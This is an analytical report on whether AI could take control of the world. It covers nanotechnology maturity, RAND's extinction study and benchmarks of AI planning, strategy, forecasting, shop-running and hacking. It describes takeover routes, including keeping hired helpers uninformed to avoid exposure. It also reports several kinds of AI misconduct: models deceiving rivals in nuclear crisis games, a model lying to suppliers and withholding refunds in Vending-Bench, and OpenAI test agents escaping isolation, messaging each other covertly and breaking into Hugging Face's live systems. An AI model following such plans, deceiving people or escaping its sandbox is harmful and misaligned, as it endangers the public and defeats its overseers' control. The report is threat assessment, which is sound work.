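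*Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Kirby, 2026) reports using this method to place two-carbon units at chosen sites and join more units to them, bond by bond, into short chains. A month later, the company's researchers added carbon atoms to a silicon crystal and removed silicon atoms from it (*Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, 2026). Future Timeline (2026) notes that the chain-building experiments took place at 4 kelvin and had not yet passed peer review. Theory helped guide this work. According to Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, two of the coauthors, Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, had contributed to more than two decades of calculations on such tools.

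These results weaken the sticky-fingers objection, at least for carbon and silicon in a cold vacuum, but they are still far from a factory. Rintamaki lists five milestones: any mechanically guided synthesis, a three-dimensional structure, a motor, an assembler and an object large enough to see. The 2026 chains are at best a start on the second. One assembler arm in Drexler's book has about four million atoms, and a microscope placing one atom a minute without a break would need more than seven years to build it. Placing atoms at chosen sites is therefore at maturity grade 2 (shown in a component test), while the factory remains at grade 1.

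### What set the two cases apart in advance

In 1938 an observer would have had trouble telling the two ideas apart. Szilard's chain reaction broke no known law, but it had no working example, and a Nobel laureate had ridiculed the whole subject. The difference became clear early in 1939, when physicists measured the number of neutrons that Szilard's idea depended on. Much difficult engineering remained, but they now knew the basic effect was real.

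No single number could settle the matter in the same way for molecular manufacturing. It needs a series of inventions, each of which must supply the tools for the next. It is also much less tolerant of errors than a chain reaction, which multiplies itself and so is hardly affected by a few stray neutrons. A misplaced atom can jam a molecular machine. Even if 999,999 placements in a million succeeded, an arm of four million atoms would be flawless only about 2% of the time, unless its builders could find and correct the errors.

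The atomic bomb and nanotechnology also differed in funding. The US government employed well over 100,000 people on the bomb because it was at war and feared that Germany would build one. Its later nanotechnology programme mostly paid for the small-scale chemistry that Smalley favoured, and Drexler's 2007 roadmap received no funding. The slow progress since 1992 may therefore be partly due to a lack of effort, though nobody can say how much.

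Two cases are too few to show how often theoretical weapons become real, but they suggest asking whether anyone has measured the effect an imagined weapon depends on, and how many more inventions it would need. Yudkowsky says the published calculations give lower limits on what nanotechnology could do, and that those limits are enough for his story. The limits describe what a mature industry could make, but an AI would first have to get from today's microscopes to that industry, and *Nanosystems* doesn't calculate how long that would take. In 2015 Drexler didn't expect nanofactories within ten years, although he thought a well-organised effort might manage it. A superintelligence might design the intermediate machines much faster than people could, but it would still have to build and test them.

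### RAND's attempt to describe an extinction

Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, looked mainly at dangers that already exist. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025), Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon tried to refute the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They thought people might be too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed to be wiped out. Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the team asked only whether an AI could cause extinction, not whether it would try. They did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction, because some people would survive it.

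The team found no plausible way for an AI to cause human extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if it launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, some people would probably survive the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter. There are too few warheads to irradiate all farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs.

The researchers found pathogens harder to dismiss, and could neither establish that an AI using them was a likely extinction risk nor rule it out. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The team thought someone could probably design a deadlier pathogen, but isolated communities would shut themselves off, and the AI would have to reach them by other means.

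The greenhouse-gas scenario came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Extra carbon dioxide wouldn't be enough, since people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat and persist for centuries, and a quantity smaller than the world's yearly output of plastic could make the planet uninhabitable. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the team as calling this "a potential falsification of our hypothesis", though the team added that it was unclear how AI would be instrumental in it. Somebody would have to produce the gases on a vast scale for long enough without anyone stopping them.

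From the three scenarios the team derived four things that an AI would need, and it concluded that an AI lacking any of them would fail:

- the objective of causing human extinction;
- control over the key physical systems, such as chemical plants or weapons;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people and to avoid detection;
- the ability to survive and operate without people to maintain it.

The objective is a propensity, and the other three are capabilities. Vermeer considers it plausible that someone could create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

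The study gives good reason to doubt that existing weapons would easily kill everyone. It is weaker evidence of a general limit on AI, because it covers only three kinds of attack and a superintelligence might find another. The researchers note that an attacker could combine methods, for example by using nuclear weapons against the survivors of a pandemic.

### Control first, extinction later

Critics of the RAND study also object that it tested whether AI could cause extinction rather than whether it could take control. Conquerors usually show enough strength to make further resistance look hopeless, rather than killing everyone in the territory they want. In May 1940, German aircraft bombed Rotterdam, killing about a thousand people in a country of nine million, and the Dutch army surrendered. An AI that gained lasting control in a similar way could cause extinction later, by any method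 and at any speed.

The objection is sound, since a takeover as defined here requires control, not extinction. But the Dutch example understates the force required. A German army was already deep inside the country, which made the threat to bomb more cities credible. The Dutch government also carried on from London, and Allied armies later drove the Germans out. An AI that controlled a single country would likewise face the rest of the world, but if it controlled every country, nobody outside would be left to help.

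Control first would change each of RAND's requirements:

| Requirement | Rapid extinction | Control first |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | To kill everyone | Any goal that leads the AI to seek control |
| Physical systems | Enough control to carry out the attack | Enough control to coerce people for years |
| Persuasion and secrecy | Until the attack can no longer fail | Until people can no longer resist effectively |
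| Survival without maintainers | Soon after the attack | Only once people stop working for the AI |

The last row makes the most difference. An AI in control could leave engineers in their jobs and take decades to build robots that replace them. It would not need those robots at the start, but until they were ready it would depend on people who could strike, sabotage equipment or work badly, and keeping their cooperation would be a long political problem.

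An AI might also gain control without any single attack. According to The Debrief, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh thinks AI-related harms could gradually weaken society until a critical event causes an irreversible collapse. But a collapse is different from rule by an AI, and it might also harm an AI that still needed power stations.

### Running industry without people

The RAND team expects that if a pandemic killed enough people, the infrastructure AI depends on "would almost certainly shut down". Grid operators have to match supply and demand from second to second, and many power stations need regular deliveries of fuel, so a grid without staff might fail within days. Computer chips would last longer. If a tenth of an AI's working processors failed each year and nobody replaced them, about a third would still work after ten years. An AI with its own solar panels and batteries might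 therefore keep running for some time on its existing chips.

An AI that took over would eventually have to make new chips. A chip factory costs billions of dollars and takes years to build, and it depends on very pure chemicals and specialised machines from many suppliers. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the most advanced machines for printing circuits. An AI that seized a chip factory but not its suppliers would run out of parts.

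Robots already do much of the handling inside such factories, but people install and repair them. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in use in 2024. Most of them repeat set motions at a fixed station, and they are dependable because their makers have restricted the task. Repair work is harder to restrict. A technician may have to climb to a damaged cable, work out what went wrong, and fetch and adapt a part that doesn't quite fit. Humanoid robots have begun to work in some factories and warehouses, but they mostly carry and load.

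In 2026, robots for narrow factory tasks are at grade 5, while robots for general repair in unfamiliar places have only reached tests and trials. No power grid, chip industry or repair network runs without people. An industry in which machines maintain and replace all the machines is at grade 1. Of RAND's three capabilities, surviving without human maintainers is probably the furthest from existing technology.

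Better software could narrow the gap without new hardware, because a mechanical arm becomes more useful when a more capable program controls it. RAND warns policymakers that millions of robots might one day be only "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries". An AI would then not need to build robots, because people would already own them. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of "Robot Insurgency", a RAND exercise on a similar scenario in which participants played senior members of the US National Security Council. The exercise helps officials prepare, but the robots' abilities are part of the scenario, so it provides no evidence of when real robots could do the same.

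### Where the resources would come from

Takeover stories often begin with an AI that already has laboratories, factories or an army, and sceptics object that this skips the hardest part, which is getting them. Even rich organisations with government support build slowly. The F-35 fighter, for example, took about fifteen years from first design to large-scale production. An AI acting on its own would have to buy materials and find premises, and governments could freeze its accounts or cut off its supplies.

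*Set Sail For Fail?* answers the objection without relying on futuristic technology. It assumes that advanced nanotechnology is impossible, that the AI can manipulate people no better than the most skilled con artist, and that the AI can improve itself only a little. Such an AI could still think fast, remember everything and plan well. It would probably begin with hacking, bribery and impersonation over the internet. Later it would have to find ways to give orders to people, and plausibly to build robots. *Set Sail For Fail?* concedes that the same system would achieve nothing in the middle of the Amazon jungle, because its opportunities come from a world where customers can rent computers anonymously and people often deal with one another through screens.

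An AI could pay or persuade people to do the physical work, and AI systems can already persuade people in experiments. Using helpers would also make the plan harder to keep secret. If each helper independently had a 1% chance of exposing it, the plan would stay secret only 37% of the time with a hundred helpers and almost never with a thousand. The AI could improve these odds by telling none of them what the work was for, since someone who rents out a warehouse or delivers a machine would then have little to expose. An investigator could still connect the payments, deliveries and odd requests.

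The Manhattan Project shows how far such secrecy can go. Most of its workers did not know what they were making, and the public learned of it only after the attack on Hiroshima, although Soviet spies had known for years. But a government funded the project, took land for it and could imprison people who talked. An AI that a government had put in charge of its weapons programme would have the same advantages, but a hidden AI would have none of them.

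## Tests of planning, strategy and prediction in AI models

A hidden AI with no government behind it would have to plan unusually well. Researchers can't test this by letting an AI attempt a takeover, so they have tested AI models on the skills it would need, usually one at a time. These skills are finding a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, learning how an unfamiliar situation works, outmanoeuvring opponents, predicting events the AI doesn't control and keeping a project going for months.

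### Finding a plan in a fully described world

A formal planning task, like those in Bylander's theorem, asks for a list of actions that reaches a goal in a small, fully described world. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025, revised 2026) gives the example of a truck that has to deliver a package to London. Suppose the truck and the package are both in Paris. "Load" puts a package on a truck in the same city, "drive" moves the truck to a connected city, and "unload" takes the package off. The plan is to load, drive and unload, in that order. A program can check the plan step by step, confirming that each action is allowed and that the package ends up in London, without relying on human judgment.

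A three-step plan is easy, but testers can make the tasks as large as they like. The hardest block-stacking tasks in this study have up to 477 blocks and need more than a thousand steps, and a single illegal step makes the whole plan invalid.

Language models used to be very bad at planning. In the early 2020s, they often failed the usual test, which involved rearranging at most five blocks and never needed more than 16 steps. Several studies from that period concluded that the models couldn't plan at all, and that they produced text that looked like a plan without reasoning through its steps. That conclusion was reasonable for those models, but it no longer holds.

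Corrêa and colleagues wrote 360 new tasks, 45 for each of eight kinds of problem from the 2023 International Planning Competition. They compared the models, working without tools, with three classical planners, which are programs written specifically to search for plans. Each planner had half an hour and 8 gigabytes of memory per task. In a second round, the researchers replaced every name with a random string, so that words like "truck" or "drive" no longer gave the models any hints. The planners ignore names, so this didn't affect them.

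| System | Tasks solved, original names | Tasks solved, scrambled names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (language model) | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |
| DecStar (classical planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 (language model) | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (classical planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (language model) | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 (language model) | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 (language model) | 0 | 0 |

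The scrambled tasks test whether a model is only recalling similar problems from its training. Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning shows that it still recognised four of the eight kinds of problem from their structure alone. For example, it might notice that a puzzle about unnamed objects on a grid was Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes. But recognition doesn't seem to explain its score. Scrambling reduced its total by seven both on the four kinds it recognised (from 104 to 97) and on the four it never recognised (from 141 to 134).

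Gemini's lead over the planners is smaller than it looks. It was much better at some kinds of problem and much worse at others. For instance, it solved only 16 of the 45 tasks about directing rovers, while LAMA solved 34. Using the best of the three planners for each kind of problem would have solved 253 tasks, more than Gemini did. The test also accepted any valid plan, however roundabout, and classical planners are still well ahead at finding the shortest one.

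The models also need far more computing power than classical planners. A classical planner typically solves a task within seconds on one ordinary processor core, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of memory on specialised chips to run. This difference matters to a delivery company, but probably not to an AI planning a takeover, because the AI could run a classical planner whenever a problem suited one.

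The length of the plans is probably the most relevant finding for takeover. Small error rates add up over a long plan, but GPT-5 produced a valid plan with 1,729 steps. A system that got each step right 99.9% of the time, independently, would have only an 18% chance of completing a plan that long without a mistake. The task, moving passengers by lift, was repetitive, and this plan was the longest by far. Still, it shows that a model can keep a very long chain of steps consistent when the effects of each step are exactly specified.

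In a formal planning test, somebody has already listed every object, every possible action and every result. A planner in real life rarely has that knowledge. Formal planning is therefore a component test, grade 2 on the maturity scale, of one part of what a takeover would require.

### Working out the rules

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) presents a test made up of small video games in which the model has to discover both the rules and the goal. Each game is played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, but isn't told what these actions do or how to win. The games use no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and their designers avoided making them resemble existing games. Each has at least six levels, and the later ones combine what the player should have learned earlier.

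The score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with people who were also new to the game, so trying everything lowers it. Time spent thinking doesn't count, because the game waits for the next move. The designers also ran random play for a million steps to check that luck alone wouldn't get a player past the introductory level.

People can solve all the games. In March 2026 the best AI models scored below 1%. This seemed to reveal a serious weakness, because a planner can't achieve much in a world it doesn't understand. By September, OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, had scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on how the testers connected it to the games.

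The difference comes from what the model could remember. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official set-up discarded the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every move. The model therefore had to work out the game again each time from a record of moves and brief notes, and the set-up deleted the oldest moves when the record grew too long. When OpenAI's researchers kept the reasoning and summarized old moves instead of deleting them, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

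OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but the ARC Prize Foundation then ran both set-ups itself. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives 62.7% for the standard set-up, in which Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The 99.9% comes from a set-up that uses OpenAI's own memory features and cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the standard one. Astra scored 96.7% with those features even when its reasoning setting was turned off, so memory mattered more than extra thought before each move.

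Which figure to use depends on the question. Models can only be compared fairly if they are tested in the same way. News coverage often set Astra's 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that those scores come from different set-ups. The like-for-like figures are 62.7% and 7.8%, which is still a huge jump. The 99.9% is more informative about what a model can do, because anyone who wanted the model to succeed would give it a memory, and the earlier low scores were partly due to poor elicitation.

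With the memory features and at its highest reasoning setting, Astra also used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The comparison group was about 500 members of the public, whom the foundation hadn't selected for skill at puzzles. In another set-up, where Astra could write and run code, it built a small set of tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, added the rules of combat, modelled the patrols and kept checking its predictions against what happened.

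This is close to what a scientist or strategist does in an unfamiliar situation, and it removes one reason to think that models can only apply methods they have already seen. But the games are small, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. A patrol that follows a fixed route is also much easier to model than a guard who suspects someone is watching. ARC Prize acknowledges that the games don't represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world, and doesn't claim that Astra is AGI.

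### Opponents who respond

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects accounts of how AI programs have beaten the best human players at many games, often with strategies that people had overlooked. In 2016 DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that was so unconventional that some players thought the operator had made a mistake. The move helped AlphaGo win the game, and Go players have since adopted the idea. In 2017 the poker program Libratus beat champions by placing unusually large bets that top players weren't making at the time. Its successor, Pluribus, beat professionals in six-player games.

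These cases show that a machine can beat the best human players at strategy, even in games with hidden cards. But the programs learned by trial and error. A program such as AlphaGo can play millions of practice games against itself because a game takes seconds and its rules never change. No one can replay a coup or a war this way. An AI could practise in a simulation, but it would learn what wins in the simulation, including strategies that work only because the designers got something wrong.

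Diplomacy is closer to politics. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which seven players move armies on a map of Europe, each trying to control a majority of the map's 34 supply centres. Nobody can do this alone for long, so the players negotiate in private between moves. Their promises aren't binding, but a player who breaks them too often may run out of allies.

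In 2022 Meta entered a system called Cicero in an anonymous online league for the board game Diplomacy. Cicero predicted what the other players would do, chose its own moves and then wrote messages to support those moves. Over 40 games, it scored more than twice the average of the human players and ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than once. This was early evidence that an AI could combine strategy with negotiation against people. But Meta had built Cicero for this one game. Every player in the league was also competing with every other, so it wasn't a contest between the machine and a united group of people.

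Talking well is also only part of winning. In a large collection of games between people, Li and colleagues found that players who discussed specific moves gained more supply centres that year, but the correlation was only 0.24. The correlation may not be causal, because players with more at stake on the board may have more to discuss.

### Simulated nuclear crises

General-purpose models can now play strategic games without special training. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash act as leaders of rival nuclear powers. They played 21 games with 329 turns in all. Each pair played six games, and each model played itself once.

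On every turn, each leader assessed the situation and predicted the other's next move. Each then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Neither side saw the other's choice until both had chosen. Sometimes an accident made a nuclear action more extreme than the leader had intended, and only that leader knew it was an accident. A side won by gaining enough territory or by being ahead when time ran out.

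The rankings reversed when the scenario had a deadline:

| Model | Wins and losses without a deadline | Wins and losses with a deadline | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 8–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 6–6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 4–8 |

(The table leaves out the three games that models played against themselves.)

Claude did well in the open-ended games partly through selective deception. When little was at stake, its actions matched its announcements 84% of the time, which made it look reliable. At higher levels of conflict, it usually went further than it had announced. GPT-5.2 consistently signalled and showed restraint, and its opponents learned to exploit this. It abandoned this restraint when it faced defeat at a deadline. In one game, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 of 12 and interpreted GPT-5.2's failure to carry out an earlier threat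 as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won.

A tester who had seen only the open-ended games might have called GPT-5.2 a poor strategist. The deadline games suggest that it had the ability but tended not to use it without a deadline, so its record in the open-ended games reflects propensity as well as capability. This is a problem for safety testing, because a small change in the situation may bring out an ability that earlier tests seemed to rule out. The evidence is thin, though, because GPT-5.2's losing record covers four games, and other features of the deadline scenarios may have caused some of the change.

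The rules also favour aggression. Within limits, the side that escalates further in a turn gains territory in proportion to the gap. The game has no voters, generals or allies to restrain a leader. No model made even a small concession, which may be a disturbing sign about the models or a sensible response to the scoring. Payne finds that opponents backed down after only 25% of nuclear-level moves, but those opponents were also models playing under the same rules.

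The main limitation is that the models played only against other models. The results show that they can deceive, model an opponent's beliefs and exploit a reputation, but can't show whether any of them would beat an experienced diplomat or general. Claude's opponents repeatedly failed to notice a visible pattern of deception, so they may not have been demanding opponents.

### Predicting what will happen

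A strategist also has to predict events it doesn't control. Testing this on past events is unreliable because the outcomes may be in the model's training data. Researchers therefore ask models about events that haven't happened yet.

In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) asked models to predict which of two American technology projects would raise more money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Each model compared every possible pair of 30 projects in both orders, making 870 comparisons. Together, 346 managers made the same comparisons, and three investors with business-school training ranked all 30 projects on camera without digital help. Everyone read the same anonymous summaries of about 500 words. The researchers registered the predictions before the fundraising closed.

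They then compared each ranking with the money the projects had raised, using a correlation that is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for a random one. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.74. The best investor scored 0.45, the worst 0.04, and the managers as a group 0.19. Gemini ordered 79% of pairs of projects correctly, and the best investor 67%.

The model clearly beat the managers, but its lead over the best investor could plausibly be luck, because there were only 30 projects (*p* = 0.063, just above the usual threshold of 0.05). The models may also have had an advantage because GPT-5 wrote the summaries, and because people normally judge such projects from pictures and videos as well.

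The ranking also doesn't show that the crowd of managers was good at spotting the winners, though bad at ordering the mediocre projects. This would matter to an investor because the projects raised between $10 and about $482,000, with most of the money going to a few big successes. Csaszar and colleagues calculated, in effect, what share of the money raised by the true top five went to each forecaster's five favourites. The managers captured 85%, about as much as many of the strongest models, while the best investor captured 50%.

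Skilled forecasters are a harder standard than managers or investors. ForecastBench, an ongoing test by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares models with superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting tournaments. It uses the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and giving an 80% chance to an event that happened scores 0.04. In results from October 2025, adjusted for the difficulty of the questions, superforecasters averaged 0.081, ahead of the best model, GPT-4.5, at 0.101. GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025, so this result is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

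In the Metaculus Cup, people and programs answer the same forecasting questions about current events. A system from the British company Mantic came eighth in the summer 2025 cup and fourth in the autumn one, ahead of nearly all of the several hundred entrants. It uses language models within a larger program that gathers news and combines forecasts, so its rank reflects the whole system rather than a single model. By the end of 2025, then, AI systems could forecast public events nearly as well as very good human forecasters.

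This would be a useful skill for a planner, but not a decisive one. A forecaster can be somewhat better than its rivals at questions a few weeks or months ahead without contradicting chaos theory, and these results show only that modest kind of advantage. The questions also concern events that the forecaster doesn't influence. Kickstarter backers, for example, don't change their plans because a model has predicted a purchase. In a takeover, the hardest predictions would be about how people respond to the AI's own moves, including moves nobody has made before. Csaszar and colleagues say their test leaves out this kind of interaction.

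### Running a shop

A planner can make good individual decisions and still fail at a project if it loses track of what it is doing. Vending-Bench, a simulation by the company Andon Labs, tests for this by having a model run a deliberately routine vending machine business. The model starts with $500, orders stock by email, sets prices and pays a small daily fee for the machine. The tasks are easy, but the model has to keep doing them over thousands of messages.

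In the first results, from early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, ending with about $2,200 on average, compared with $844 for the one person who tried. But every model had runs that failed. In one of them, the model made a small error in reading a delivery schedule, which led it to decide that the business had closed and to try to report the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a crime.

Later models are much steadier. Andon Labs' second version of the test lasts a simulated year and includes suppliers who overcharge. Gemini 3 Pro finished with an average of about $5,500 in November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 with about $8,000 in February 2026. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could make around $63,000, so both models made a profit but far less than was possible. Opus 4.6 had been told to do whatever it took to maximise its money, and it lied to suppliers and promised refunds that it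 didn't pay. The lies are evidence of what a model will do under such instructions, though the people they worked on were simulated.

Models did worse when they had to deal with real people. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, in an experiment called Project Vend. The shop lost money in the first month. The model sold metal cubes for less than they cost, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked and told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer models with better tools for tracking stock and costs mostly made a profit, but staff could still talk them into bad deals. When the *Wall Street Journal* tried a similar machine in its newsroom, reporters persuaded it to give away its stock, including a games console, and it ended up more than $1,000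 in debt.

Running a small shop is therefore at grade 4 (shown in the world), since a model has done it in a real office, but not dependably enough in these trials for grade 5. The customers who caused the losses did so for fun, with only a chat window and some free time. An intelligence service would look for the same weaknesses more patiently. Newer models may well be harder to fool, but a good score in the simulation wouldn't prove it, because simulated customers don't invent new tricks.

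### How a takeover would differ

All these tests have fixed rules. Even in ARC-AGI-3, where the player has to discover the rules, they don't change during a game. But a society that notices a threat can change its rules, for example by freezing bank accounts, disconnecting data centres, passing emergency laws or no longer trusting messages from strangers. A plan that depended on banks operating normally might then fail. The tests measure how well a model learns a system, but they give little evidence of whether it could keep up with opponents who redesign the system to stop it.

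These tests are also short. A person can finish most ARC-AGI-3 games in a few minutes, and Payne's open-ended games lasted about 22 turns on average. Vending-Bench covers a simulated year, and Project Vend ran for months but involved only one small shop. Researchers also measure time horizons, the length of task that a model can complete, but a longer task doesn't necessarily involve more opposition. "Lasting control over humanity" would mean managing conflicts for years while people, technology and rival AI systems all changed.

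The number of opponents also matters. The AI had one opponent in the crisis games and six in Diplomacy, but a takeover would involve many governments, companies and armed groups, most of which it couldn't observe directly. More opponents don't always make the task harder, because they may distrust each other. Conquerors have often exploited such divisions, and Cicero depended on them. But Cicero's human opponents had no reason to unite against it in particular, whereas governments that discovered an AI seizing power would have a very strong reason to unite.

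The tests require almost no secrecy. Payne's models could conceal what they intended to do next, but each action became visible at the end of the turn, and everyone knew who the players were. A hidden AI would have to conceal its existence in every purchase, message and login. This would also restrict its planning, because the quickest route to a goal is often the most conspicuous, and the planning tests don't penalise conspicuous routes. Evidence from cyberattacks is more useful here, since an intruder has to avoid detection to succeed.

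Failure in a test also has few consequences for the model. ARC-AGI-3 has an undo button, and a model that loses a crisis game can start another, so testers can report the average of many attempts or the best of several set-ups. An AI that tried and failed to take over might face a worldwide search for its copies. A success rate that looks impressive in a tournament, such as Claude's eight wins in twelve, would be reckless to rely on if the first loss ended the campaign.

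Some of these differences could make the tests underestimate AI. The formal planning study gave the models no tools, Payne used models that newer ones have since surpassed, and a takeover might involve many copies working together instead of one model playing alone. Rapid progress is also a reason to avoid confident scepticism, since ARC-AGI-3 went from nearly impossible to nearly solved in six months. But better scores on the same tests would add only a little evidence about takeover, because the tests would still leave out the same conditions.

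A more informative test would put models against experienced human teams in a many-sided game lasting weeks. The humans would know that one of the players might be a hidden AI, and they would be free to change the rules to find it. If models kept winning, the case that AI could plan well enough to dominate the world would be much stronger than it is now, although the result would still come from a simulation.

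## Autonomous cyberattacks in simulations and in real incidents

Hacking is the one feared capability for which researchers can compare laboratory tests directly with real events. AI models have attacked simulated networks for testers, and since 2025 they have also broken into real ones, sometimes when nobody had asked them to. In a real network, people may notice intruders and shut them out, a difficulty that most tests of planning omit.

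### Attacks on simulated networks

A cyber range is a mock computer network for practising attacks and defence. Attacking one is harder than solving a hacking puzzle because the attacker has to combine many steps across several machines. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, built a range called "The Last Ones" that imitates a company's network. The attack takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking full control of it, and AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete them.

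Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete the range. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it finished 3 of its 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts in May, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also finished 3 of 10 attempts at "Cooling Tower", a second range that focuses on industrial control systems and that no model had completed before.

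The apparent doubling of the success rate between April and May could be partly luck, because ten attempts are a small sample. Finishing 3 of 10 is compatible with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%, and finishing 6 of 10 with a rate of about 26% to 88%. A small improvement on each step could also double the success rate. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model would need to get past each one 96.3% of the time to finish three attempts in ten, and 98.4% of the time to finish six.

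AISI's results don't depend on Anthropic's claims about Mythos, which some sceptics thought were exaggerated, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The results may even understate what Mythos can do, because AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) and performance was still improving at that limit.

The ranges were also easier than real networks because they had no active defenders and lacked security tools that companies often use. Models weren't penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI also told the models to attack and gave them network access at the start, so they didn't have to break in. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once somebody has given it access. This puts attacks on undefended networks at maturity grade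 3 (shown in a realistic simulation), but the tests give little information about networks with active defenders.

### An espionage campaign run mostly by AI

Attackers were already using weaker models against real targets. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding tool, Claude Code, against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. A few of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign.

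That percentage measures how much of the work the AI did, but not how much each part mattered. People chose the targets, set up the system that directed the model and decided when to go further. They also had to check its results, because the model sometimes claimed to have login details that didn't work or presented public information as secret. The campaign shows that AI can do most of the work in a real attack, but not that it could have run this one without people.

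Outside security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too few technical details for them to check its account. The campaign is also poor evidence of how inclined the model is to carry out attacks, because the attackers had told it that it was doing legitimate security testing.

### The attack on Hugging Face

No person ordered or directed the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it didn't intend to release could hack. The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to break into a target program through one specified flaw. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, copies of a model that work with tools over many steps. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without open internet access.

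Many of the agents found that they could leave messages for each other on an internal service they all used for installing software. Some then found a way onto the internet. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, investigated with the help of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were on the main message board and about 700 joined the attack. The agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack were copies of the research model.

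| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training start leaving each other notes on the internal service |
| June 26–27 | Agents take control of the service. A security alert leads OpenAI's staff to the agents, but they let the test continue |
| July 4–6 | The agents' activity crashes the service. OpenAI discovers the takeover and replaces the service |
| July 7–8 | OpenAI restarts the tests. Agents set up new message boards and reach the internet |
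| July 10 | An agent finds working Hugging Face login credentials that users had left exposed online |
| July 11 | Agents run their own commands on Hugging Face's live systems |
| July 12 | Agents gain administrator-level access to parts of the network. Many agents stop running at the same moment |
| July 13 | Hugging Face cuts off the remaining agents |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that it has had a security incident |
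| July 19–20 | A new alert leads OpenAI to discover that its own agents were probably responsible |

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 parts of Hugging Face's live data-processing system, read some private data and downloaded four private collections of code. In less than 13 hours, they went from a foothold in one part of the system to high-level control in several groups of servers.

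The attack on Hugging Face moves autonomous break-ins to grade 4 (shown in the world), because the company's systems were in daily use and nobody had built in a route for an intruder to find. OpenAI calls production systems of this kind "hardened", but one company's systems aren't representative of those at banks, armies or intelligence agencies.

The agents also had advantages that a model in AISI's ranges lacks. There were hundreds of them, some ran for days, and some had much larger computing budgets than OpenAI's customers can buy. They could search the whole internet for a careless user's password. A real network may have defenders, but it also has more users and connected services, any of which may provide a way in. Results from a range could therefore underestimate what a large group of agents can do on a real network, as well as overestimate what a single agent can do.

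### Hundreds of agents working together

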